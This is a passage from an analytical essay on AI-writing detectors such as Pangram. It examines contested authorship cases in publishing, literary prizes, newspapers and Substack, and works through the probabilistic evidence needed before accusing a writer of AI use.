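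Alter (2026), in *AI Is Writing Fiction*, reported for the *New York Times* that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, heard of these claims and ran the full text through Pangram, which returned a result of 78% AI-generated. SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, from the newsletter of the publisher Sutherland House, instead says that the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy learned of the rumours while talking to a Pangram account executive. He then tracked down the British text and sent it to Pangram, which returned 78.4%.

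These may be two descriptions of the same test. Even if they were separate, running one detector twice on one novel adds almost no evidence. Agreement from other detectors is stronger evidence. SHuSH says two other services confirmed the result, and Alter says the *Times* checked passages with several tools.

Ballard told the *Times* that she had not used AI to write the novel, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) adds that Ballard said the editor did this without her knowledge and that she was pursuing legal action.

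If Ballard's defence is true, Pangram correctly detected machine text, and the dispute is about who put it there. Pangram's percentage can't settle that, because it also counts AI-assisted text. Spero described the book as "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted", and the second description fits Ballard's story quite well. A copy of the manuscript from before the editing would be much better evidence than another scan.

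In March 2026, before the dispute was resolved and a day after the *Times* approached it with the evidence, Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. Hachette said that it had carried out a long and thorough review. SHuSH is sceptical because the decision came so quickly, but the accusations had been public for months, so Hachette could have begun its review before the *Times* approached it.

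Hachette requires authors to attest that their work is original and asks them to disclose any use of AI. An author who didn't know an editor had used AI couldn't have disclosed it. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," Ballard said, as quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. McIlroy, whose own test had helped start the story, wrote that Hachette had cancelled Ballard "without a chance to defend herself in the court of public opinion".

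### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, picks five regional winners each year and then an overall winner. In May 2026, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean region with "The Serpent in the Grove". Accusations that a chatbot had written the story soon spread online, including through a post on 18 May by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026).

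Pangram labelled the story AI-generated. The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* reports that the newspaper ran its own scan and got the same result. Pangram's analysis flagged "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa" as a typical AI grouping of three, along with words such as "stubborn". Writers grouped things in threes long before chatbots existed, so these examples are much weaker evidence than the overall verdict.

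*Granta*, the literary magazine that published the winning stories, asked Anthropic's Claude about Nazir's story. The response was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". *Granta* used an earlier model than the leading ones Desai and colleagues tested in November, so the low error rates they found may not apply.

Other winners were also accused. Scroll (2026), an Indian news site, gives Pangram results for three of the five regional winners and quotes *Granta* as saying that the authors "strongly rejected" the accusations.

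The Foundation then spent a month reviewing all five stories. Somers (2026), in *Commonwealth Prize Review Concludes That "AI Was Not Used"*, notes that the Foundation used no AI tools in its review. According to its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Commonwealth Foundation, 2026), it talked in detail with the winners about how they had worked, and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It also consulted the judges. On 22 June it announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

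This decision about authorship relied on the writing process rather than a score. One of the accused, a winner from Malta, defended that approach in WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*. The writer also said that Pangram had flagged material revised or added during editing, and took this as a sign that the software was unreliable. That follows if the editors worked without AI. If an editor used AI, the flags on that material would be correct, but the author wouldn't be responsible for the AI text. Ballard says this is what happened to *Shy Girl*.

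The flags are hard to explain by bad luck. Suppose people wrote all five stories without AI and Pangram flagged three of them. If its errors were independent and its FPR were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more flags would be about 1 in 100 billion. Pangram's FPR on stories like these would have to be about 19% for that chance to reach even 1 in 20.

Such a high rate is possible, because a prize jury might favour a style that Pangram mistakes for AI. But Pangram flagged none of the fiction by 33 well-known authors in Epoch AI's test. That result is weak evidence about new writers from the Caribbean or Malta.

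The Foundation's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The Foundation saw drafts and notes that its critics had not, and spoke to the writers. It also had a stake in the result, since finding that a winner had used AI would have embarrassed its judges. How much the documents prove depends on what was in them. A time-stamped draft that shows sentences changing over several weeks is strong evidence of human writing, but a chatbot could have written the story from an outline.

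The public evidence doesn't resolve this conflict. *Granta*, citing its own editorial integrity, stopped publishing the prize's winners the same week the Foundation announced its decision. On 1 July, the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries, as Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports. It stood by the 2026 result but postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its entry rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

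### The Caine Prize

A similar dispute began in October 2026, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, worth $13,000, for "The Blue Fighter". According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged "almost the entire story as AI-generated". Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work".

The other evidence in The Week's summary is Vara's opinion that the story "has all the personality of a chatbot". That opinion adds little to the detector's result, because a critic and a detector can both be wrong about a person who writes like a chatbot.

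The Week also repeats Pangram's claimed error rate of 1 in 24,000. That rate isn't the chance that Kundizeza wrote the story, and it may not apply to prize-winning African fiction. A flag on almost a whole story is still much stronger evidence than a flag on one paragraph, because a single borderline or odd passage wouldn't produce it.

Neither the flag nor the denial proves who wrote the story. A review of drafts, like the Commonwealth Foundation's, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the style of the finished text.

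### Three newspaper opinion pieces

The University of Maryland study that scanned American newspapers with Pangram produced accusations as a by-product. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) gives the study's main sample as 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The 250,000 articles mentioned earlier are in the public database, which presumably includes opinion pieces that the researchers collected separately. Four of the study's authors worked at Pangram.

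The database listed three opinion pieces from the *Wall Street Journal*. James Taranto, an editor there, ran them through Pangram's website in spring 2026 and asked the writers how they worked. Requarth quotes the results:

| Writer | Label in the database | Taranto's scan | The writer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output into drafts |
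| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human | Doesn't use AI, but friends comment on drafts |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in text that AI had edited, and has since stopped |

All three results changed. Taranto called them "wildly inconsistent" and thought this enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram.

That goes too far, because Pangram released new versions between the study and Taranto's scans, and a new version can move a text's score across a threshold. This is most likely for texts with some AI editing, since their scores tend to fall in the middle, and much less likely for an essay written entirely by a chatbot.

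Saphier's answer also gives the detector some support, since both scans found AI in that piece and Saphier admitted to sometimes using AI-edited text. But the admission doesn't confirm the 100% figure, or even that Saphier used such text in this piece. Blum's and Spencer's answers roughly fit the more favourable of each writer's two results, but don't prove that the other result was a false positive. Someone who saw only the database would have thought worse of both writers than someone who saw only Taranto's scans.

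The study's lead author, Jenna Russell, told Taranto that "we do not accuse anyone of using AI" and that the study reported overall trends. But the database showed a label beside each writer's name, and anyone who looked up Spencer would have seen the word "AI". When Spero publicly accused a *Guardian* journalist of relying on AI, Russell replied with a link to the database and invited people to search it for "AI slop".

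### Freddie deBoer's essay

Pangram cleared an essay by the essayist Freddie deBoer as a whole but flagged one section of it. The essay, a year old, was about writers deBoer admires, and an accuser said that AI had written the section on Ta-Nehisi Coates. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer reports that he repeated the scan and got the same result. Pangram rated the section, about 300 words long, as 100% AI with high confidence.

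deBoer then paid for a licence and scanned the whole essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he broke the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those pieces human too.

deBoer denies using AI on anything he publishes. He points out that the flagged section contains odd phrases, such as "the universal rabbi of liberal virtue", which a chatbot would be unlikely to come up with. He also had little reason to cheat. The essay was already too long for many readers, so he could simply have cut the section if he hadn't wanted to write it. These arguments make his denial more plausible, but they depend on what a chatbot would write and what he would want, and neither is certain.

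The three scans can't all be right about who wrote the section. If Pangram had flagged those 300 words within the full essay, the essay's overall score would have been about 6% AI, not zero. Either the scan of the section was a false positive or the scan of the essay missed some AI-written text.

The difference likely arose because Pangram divides long documents into segments, which averaged 359 words in the scanned-book test. On its own, the Coates section probably formed a single segment. In the full essay, segment boundaries could have fallen in the middle of the section and combined its sentences with neighboring text.

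DeBoer found that he could hide chatbot text inside human writing and still get a rating of 100% human. The full essay's favourable result is therefore weak evidence that he wrote every section, even though that scan used more text.

Segments may also explain another of deBoer's complaints. He added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017, and Pangram rated the result 100% AI, though only 23% of the words were. In dozens of trials with mixed texts, he never got a score between 0% and 100%. If a 310-word text is a single segment with a single label, those are the only possible scores.

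deBoer's clearest result was a deliberate false positive. By his account, he needed only about 15 minutes to write a 100-word paragraph, arguing that free school lunches lead to communism, that Pangram rated 100% AI with high confidence. This doesn't show how often people write such paragraphs by accident. deBoer thinks that some do, and says that he taught hundreds of students, some of whom had very unusual styles.

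Like Stephen King in the earlier example, deBoer has published enough that a few false positives are likely. He estimates that his posts since ChatGPT's release contain about 18,000 paragraphs, so a critic who scanned each one separately could probably find a flagged paragraph to post.

The accusation doesn't seem to have done deBoer much harm. He has no employer to worry about and two decades of published work, and he could afford the licence. As he says, a 22-year-old writer might have none of these advantages.

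### Sally McGraw's writing sample

Most people harmed by a flag probably never appear in the news, because an editor or client can choose someone else without mentioning the flag. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for over 20 years, sent a sample to a prospective client who needed a book proposal. The client emailed back that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated.

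McGraw told NPR that she had written it all herself. She told the client the same but didn't press the matter, because the job was minor. The client paid for the samples and hired another writer. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. The client told NPR that they weren't the deciding factor and that the choice was based on experience and fit.

It is therefore uncertain whether the flags were correct and whether they made any difference. Agreement among several detectors is stronger evidence than one flag, but they can all misclassify the same writer's work, as they did with some of the TOEFL essays. NPR doesn't name the tools the client used, so their error rates are unknown too.

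McGraw has since changed how she writes. She avoids certain words and constructions, no longer uses em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency will look human. Someone who had used AI could make the same changes, so they aren't evidence either way. But having to write this way is a burden on an honest writer, and false positive rates don't measure it.

Editors also struggle with the number of submissions. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 a month in 2021. By February 2023 that had doubled, and its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions. Clarke doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, and he told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." He does think some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings.

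Clarke's rule protects a writer's reputation, since nobody else hears of the flag. But it also means a writer may lose work without learning why, and so can't offer drafts or ask for a second opinion, whereas McGraw could at least reply to the client.

A university can't turn down an essay in this way, because penalising a student requires a finding of misconduct. Several universities have stopped using detectors. New York University, where Requarth teaches, has disabled Turnitin's detector. The University of Texas at Austin has banned third-party detectors for evaluating student work. It warned instructors who buy one on a personal credit card that they may be "personally liable for paying any damages or legal costs".

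### Substack lets readers scan for themselves

On 21 July 2026, Chris Best, chief executive of the newsletter platform Substack, announced a partnership with Pangram that let readers check writers without leaving the site. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who used to work at Substack, had repeatedly urged the company to work with Pangram. According to CJR, she introduced Spero to Best in June.

Substack readers can scan a post, note, reply or comment to get an estimate of how much of it a person wrote. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* reports that this works only on texts longer than 100 words that were published after the announcement, so deBoer's year-old essay would not have qualified.

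Substack shows a scan's result only to the reader who asked for it, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. ("Claudefishing" is Best's word for passing off a chatbot's writing as a person's.) This does less damage than a public label, though the reader can still post a screenshot.

Substack writers can scan their own drafts before publishing and add a statement called "How I make this", which explains how they work and whether they use AI. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'* quotes a Substack spokesperson as saying that writers can turn detection off for a post before or after publication. They can also report and remove scans they believe are mistaken.

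According to the spokesperson, writers must believe a scan is wrong to use these options, but they don't have to prove it. That protects victims of false positives, who may have no proof. But a writer who publishes a chatbot's posts could use the same options, so readers can infer very little from a missing scan.

Some of the objections came from writers who use AI openly and resent having to justify it. Mack Collier, who runs a small newsletter, told readers that AI made the writing better and that he wouldn't apologise for using it. The rest came from writers who don't use AI and fear being falsely flagged. The ghostwriter Alice Lemee said that a single false accusation could almost irreversibly damage a writer's reputation.

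Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI on Substack, worried that detectors would falsely flag work by non-native English speakers and neurodivergent writers. The best evidence on non-native speakers suggests that Pangram falsely flags their work much less often than the detectors of 2023 did. Illingworth also argued that scanning, however accurate, starts from suspicion and leaves no room for a conversation between writer and reader. He liked the "How I make this" statements because they invite one.

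Best defended the scans on the grounds that readers should know what they are getting. He said Substack has nothing against writers who use AI, and the company said the scans don't affect which posts it recommends. Spero put the case for readers more bluntly, asking, "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" Substack concedes that the tool can't detect whether a writer took real care over a post, only whether AI shaped the words.

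Other critics doubted that the feature would work for long. The software developer Perry Metzger argued that anyone with access to a detector can use it to train a model that evades detection. Mor Naaman, who researches the subject, expected writers to scan their own posts and rewrite whatever the detector flags. Substack's draft checker makes that easy, whether the writer wants to avoid a false accusation or disguise a chatbot's work.

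## What evidence is needed before accusing an author?

Accusing someone of breaking a rule with AI involves four claims, which Schnell arranges in a chain:

1. The text resembles machine-written text.
2. A machine wrote it.
3. This person used the machine.
4. By doing so, this person broke a rule.

None of these follows from the one before without further evidence or assumptions. Schnell thinks a detector can help with the first two at most.

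### From a flag to a broken rule

A flag is good evidence that a text resembles AI writing if the detector was given the right text. According to Las Vergnas, Pangram 4.1's model card lists AI translations and reference sections as out of scope, and PDF text extraction as a possible source of errors. An accuser should therefore check what text went into the detector.

To conclude that a machine wrote the text, the accuser needs to know the detector's error rates on similar writing and roughly how much of that writing is machine-written. Other explanations for the text's resemblance to machine writing also have to be unlikely. One such explanation is human editing. Park and colleagues compared 135,389 manuscripts with professionally edited versions and found that detectors' responses correlated with how heavily the editors had revised the text.

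The finished text rarely helps establish the third claim, which is about a person. For example, no scan could show whether Mia Ballard or her editor put AI text into *Shy Girl*, but emails between them might.

For the last claim, the accuser needs the rule that applied when the person was writing. Many universities allow light AI editing, but Karr and colleagues found that detectors often flag it. The rules can also be vague. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that universities restrict AI "in assessment" without saying when an assessment starts. A student who brainstorms with a chatbot on the day the teacher sets an essay may or may not be breaking such a rule.

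Each of these doubts makes the whole accusation less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a machine wrote an essay. If it did, there is a 95% chance that the student used it, and if so, a 90% chance that this broke a rule. The chance that the whole accusation is true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%. A perfect detector would raise that by less than one percentage point.

### How sure does the accuser need to be?

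That depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, C1 the cost of a false accusation and C2 the cost of missing a real case. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C2. Accusing is the less costly choice only if

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the only doubt is whether a machine wrote the text, p is the probability that a machine wrote it. Otherwise, p has to cover every claim the accusation depends on.

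If a false accusation and a missed case are equally bad, the evidence needs to make guilt more than 50% likely. Many universities use this standard in misconduct cases, under the name "balance of probabilities" or "preponderance of the evidence". If a false accusation is 10 times worse, the threshold rises to 91%, and if it is 100 times worse, the threshold is 99%.

Testing a detector cannot determine how harmful a false accusation is compared with missing AI-written text. Requarth quotes one reader who considers a false accusation mostly a nuisance, except in settings with formal penalties, such as universities. Another reader thinks the possibility that "innocent people get attacked and possibly ruined" is enough to rule detectors out. Requarth finds both positions acceptable because they are about how much risk to tolerate and who should bear it. Taken literally, the second reader's view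 requires 100% certainty before an accusation, which no evidence about authorship could provide.

The ratio also depends on what the accuser plans to do. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Action | C1 / C2 | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the author privately | 0.25 | 20% |
| Reject a submission without giving a reason | 2 | 67% |
| Accuse the author in public | 50 | 98% |
| Expel a student | 100 | 99% |

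A private question can rest on weaker evidence because a mistake does little harm. Emi contrasts AI detection with cancer screening, where a false alarm only leads to more tests but a miss can be fatal. When the result is punishing a student, the false alarm is the worse error, but a polite question is much like a follow-up test. The Broward County school district in Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, uses Turnitin this way. Its director of innovative learning told Michigan Public (2025) that the tool helps with "conversation and feedback, not grading."

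So little evidence is enough only if the question is private and carries no threat. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites research in which students who had faced proceedings for contract cheating (having someone else do their work) described "mess, stress and trauma". A formal case can put students through this even if they are eventually cleared, so opening one should require more evidence than asking a question.

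A writer whose piece is rejected loses one sale, and another editor may still buy the piece. But if every editor uses the same detector, a writer whose style it tends to flag could lose every sale, so editors should require stronger evidence in that case.

A public accusation can do as much damage as an expulsion, and it usually comes without a hearing. Publicly labelling a post as AI-written is less serious if the site allows AI writing. Since July 2026, the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has labelled posts "Partly", "Mostly" or "~Entirely" AI-written based only on their Pangram scores. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can check a draft's label before publishing and dispute it afterwards. The label covers only the first two claims in Schnell's chain, because using AI doesn't break the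 forum's rules. If the forum banned AI writing, the same label would amount to an accusation of misconduct.

The rule also shows how strong the evidence has to be. The accuser should act only if the odds that the accusation is true exceed C1/C2. If 10% of essays are machine-written, the odds start at 1 to 9, so raising them to 100 to 1 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 900. A flag from a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and an FPR of 0.01% has a ratio of 9,500, which is more than enough for the claim that a machine wrote the essay. With an FPR of 1%, the ratio is only 95, so the accuser needs other evidence with a ratio of about 10.

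### Why a second detector adds less than it seems

Running the essay through a second detector can provide some of that extra evidence, but it provides less if both detectors tend to wrongly flag the same human texts. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 95% and an FPR of 1%. If their errors are independent, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 95 × 95, or 9,025. If the second detector instead flags half of the human texts that the first one wrongly flags, its flag has a ratio of only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the combined ratio is about 180. At a base rate of 10%, that gives a 95% chance that the essay is machine-written, which is still below 99%.

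Different detectors can make the same errors. All seven that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 20% of the TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, with an average false positive rate of 61.3%, all seven would have flagged the same essay at most 0.613⁷, or about 3%, of the time.

A flag from a second detector can strengthen the evidence against an author. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the false positives of Binoculars and the open-source Pangram model on old web pages were practically independent. For pages like those, a second flag adds almost as much evidence as it would alone. Bassett and colleagues argue that agreement between detectors would only reflect shared flaws, but that is too strong for detectors that work in different ways.

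Agreement between two detectors may be weaker evidence for essays than for web pages. The Pangram model's false positives were concentrated on certain websites, probably because page templates triggered them, and there was no particular reason to expect Binoculars to wrongly flag the same pages. An essay may instead have a plain, predictable style that misleads both detectors.

Two detectors from the same company can also miss the same texts. On the RAID benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-written texts that the open-source Pangram model had missed, but only 4% of those the open-source model had caught. If both detectors clear an author, that is therefore weaker evidence of human authorship than two independent verdicts would be.

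Some other checks rely on the same evidence as the detector. In *How to collect evidence for an AI academic integrity case*, Emi (2025) recommends looking for phrases that chatbots overuse, and says that many of them together are very strong evidence. Emi also explains that Pangram bases its verdict on many weak signals in the text, so a teacher who cites "delve" and "tapestry" alongside a Pangram flag may be counting the same signals twice.

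Emi also suggests giving the assignment to ChatGPT and comparing its essay with the student's. Bassett and colleagues object that two answers to the same question will often have the same structure. A fairer test would include essays that other students wrote under supervision. If those resemble ChatGPT's essay as closely as the accused student's does, the similarity comes from the assignment.

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote the text is worse than using a detector. A chatbot normally has no access to what it wrote for other people, so it judges the text by its style, as a detector does. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes how the lawyer Antony Haynes showed ChatGPT seven excerpts of his own writing from before the pandemic. ChatGPT gave each at least a 30% chance of being AI-written, and gave one a 60% to 80% chance. The leading models of late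 2026 are far better at judging prose, but they still judge it by its style.

Human judges can help if they work separately. In a University of Maryland study that Emi cites, individual experts were 92.7% accurate, while the majority vote of five experts misclassified only one of 300 texts. If the experts' errors were independent, a majority of five would be wrong about once in 290 texts, which is close to the study's result. Emi also encourages judges to discuss the signals they noticed. They should vote first, because one person's suspicion can easily influence the others.

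### Evidence of how the author worked

Drafts, notes and version histories give information that the finished text doesn't contain. Emi mentions Draftback, a browser extension that replays the history of a Google Docs file, so a teacher can see whether the student typed and revised the essay or pasted it in all at once.

This evidence can be faked. A student can retype a chatbot's essay or have an extension called "Human Auto Typer" type it. Bassett and colleagues say that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a history that looks like a person's. Records that somebody else saw at the time are harder to fake. The ABA Journal article describes a law student whose school accused her of using AI for an appellate brief. She had spent eight weeks on it and had extensive documentation, including her instructor's feedback, and the school dismissed the case.

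Missing drafts are much weaker evidence. If 40% of honest students keep no drafts, and 80% of those who used a chatbot can't produce any, then a lack of drafts has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Bassett and colleagues also consider it unfair to penalise students for not keeping records nobody told them to keep. A university that wants drafts should ask for them when it sets the assignment.

If an essay cites invented sources, the university can act on them without proving where they came from. Chatbots sometimes cite papers that don't exist, but both Emi and Bassett and colleagues, who disagree about much else, say that submitting made-up references is misconduct in itself. An accurate bibliography doesn't show that a person wrote the essay, because newer AI tools often cite real papers.

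Questioning the author creates new evidence. Schnell compares this with the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine by asking questions. A detector has to make do with the text it receives, but an interrogator can choose each question in light of the last answer. If TV(π) is the total variation distance between the two respondents' answers under a questioning strategy π, then

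smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − the largest possible TV(π))

This is the earlier formula for detectors, except that the interrogator can try to increase the total variation distance (TV) through questioning. A teacher might ask why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument still works under a different assumption.

But good answers show that a student understands the essay, not that the student wrote it. Someone who studied a chatbot's essay carefully could do well, while a nervous student, or one who writes more fluently than they speak, could do badly on their own work. Bassett and colleagues argue that students under investigation have a right to silence. They suggest making the discussion part of the assessment, so that a student who refuses to take part fails the assessment but isn't found guilty of misconduct.

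If a student confesses voluntarily when a teacher confronts them, that is good evidence they used AI, especially if they also provide the chat log. Bassett and colleagues give such confessions too little weight when they say that a confession no more validates the detector than a horoscope that comes true validates astrology. But a confession made under threat of a harsher penalty is much weaker evidence, because an innocent student might also confess to avoid that penalty.

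Supervised writing shows what a person can do without AI, but not who wrote an earlier essay. People often write worse in an hour under exam conditions than in three weeks at home. Emi suggests comparing a suspicious essay with the student's previous work and looking for a sudden jump in quality. Bassett and colleagues reply that writing changes with feedback, the subject and the student's health, and that a suspicious teacher tends to notice only the differences.

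A better use of supervised writing is to run the detector on it. If the detector flags half of a student's supervised essays, a flag on the student's homework has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, however low the detector's average FPR is. If it flags none, that is reassuring, but ten unflagged essays on their own only rule out a personal FPR above about 26%. Garland recommends building a profile of each student's writing over time, which would provide more essays for this test.

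### Can a score be enough by itself?

Bassett and colleagues think universities shouldn't use detectors at all. They list several kinds of evidence, including detector results, stylistic clues, missing drafts, silence and confessions under pressure, and say no combination of them can make misconduct more likely than not.

A detector's flag can make it probable that an essay is machine-written even if nobody knows the base rate, which is the share of essays that are machine-written. If a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, a flagged essay is more likely than not to be machine-written unless fewer than about one essay in 9,500 is. Few universities could believe that their base rate is so low. The objection that the base rate is unknown is therefore wrong as a claim about probability.

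An accused student can argue that a detector's measured false positive rate may not apply to them. Developers mostly measure these rates on writing from before chatbots, and students who read AI text every day may have started to write like it. An accused student also can't question the detector's reasoning. Turnitin says that its model's individual predictions "may not always be explainable" in simple terms, and students can't see its report unless an instructor shares it.

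Bassett and colleagues also imagine a detector with a false positive rate of zero that catches 23 students who submitted AI-written reports and misses 11 others. They conclude that such a detector measures how bad students are at hiding their AI use. That is a fair complaint about unequal enforcement, but it is no reason to think any of the 23 are innocent.

Turnitin and Pangram take the middle position that a score can start an inquiry but shouldn't settle it. Turnitin's current guide says that its percentage should not be "the sole basis for action" and that the company does not determine whether misconduct occurred. Turnitin's help page *AI Writing Detection* refers more narrowly to "adverse actions against a student", so a teacher could still start a conversation because of a score alone.

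Pangram's *AI detection for educators* calls detection "a decision-support tool, not a disciplinary weapon" and advises against basing academic penalties on it alone. Emi wrote in 2025 that a positive result "can never stand alone" when a school considers punishment. Requarth quotes Spero as saying that Pangram should "never be the ending arbiter", though Spero has also publicly accused a *Guardian* journalist of relying on AI.

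The University at Buffalo has a similar rule. After one of its students cleared herself of accusations based on Turnitin's results, the university told the ABA Journal that instructors "must have additional evidence" to meet its standard of proof. The rule does little if that evidence is weak. A teacher could point to a few suspicious phrases in a flagged text and claim to have followed the rule, even though the phrases add almost no evidence beyond the flag.

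Others trust the best detectors more. Wheeler considers Pangram's false positive rate very low and agreed with a reader that bloggers could usefully attach its reports to their posts as evidence of human writing. The EA Forum's moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it internally to decide which posts needed an AI disclosure. But they usually could not independently check who wrote a post, so their assessment may partly reflect Pangram's agreement with their own impressions. Neither Wheeler nor the moderators say that a flag alone justifies punishment, and Wheeler calls falsely accusing a student "very bad".

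Reported error rates can support trusting a detector when it flags a text as machine-written. In 2023, the computer scientist Soheil Feizi proposed a false positive rate of 0.01% as the acceptable limit for detectors used on students, according to TRAILS's *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers*. Pangram 4's reported rate of 0.0041% is within that limit, while Turnitin promises only to stay under 1%. But Feizi also wanted detectors tested on real student essays, with separate results for each subgroup, and few such tests exist so far.

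Requarth compares Pangram to fingerprint analysis. Bite-mark analysis is junk science, DNA testing is excellent but not perfect, and fingerprinting is in between. In one of the better studies, examiners affiliated with the FBI made false matches about once in 1,000 comparisons. Requarth thinks some people demand that Pangram be as reliable as DNA testing, while others dismiss it as if it were bite-mark analysis. The comparison fits the strength of the evidence, but a fingerprint points to a particular person, and a Pangram flag doesn't show who used the AI.

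Courts can tolerate errors in fingerprint evidence partly because they have rules of evidence, cross-examination and appeals. These safeguards are imperfect, and Requarth notes that juries almost never hear an error rate for fingerprints. But when someone is accused on Substack, the only evidence may be a screenshot of a score, posted by a reader who doesn't understand what the score means. Writers can dispute individual scans, but Requarth knows of no plan by Substack or Pangram to measure how often the scans are wrong in actual use.
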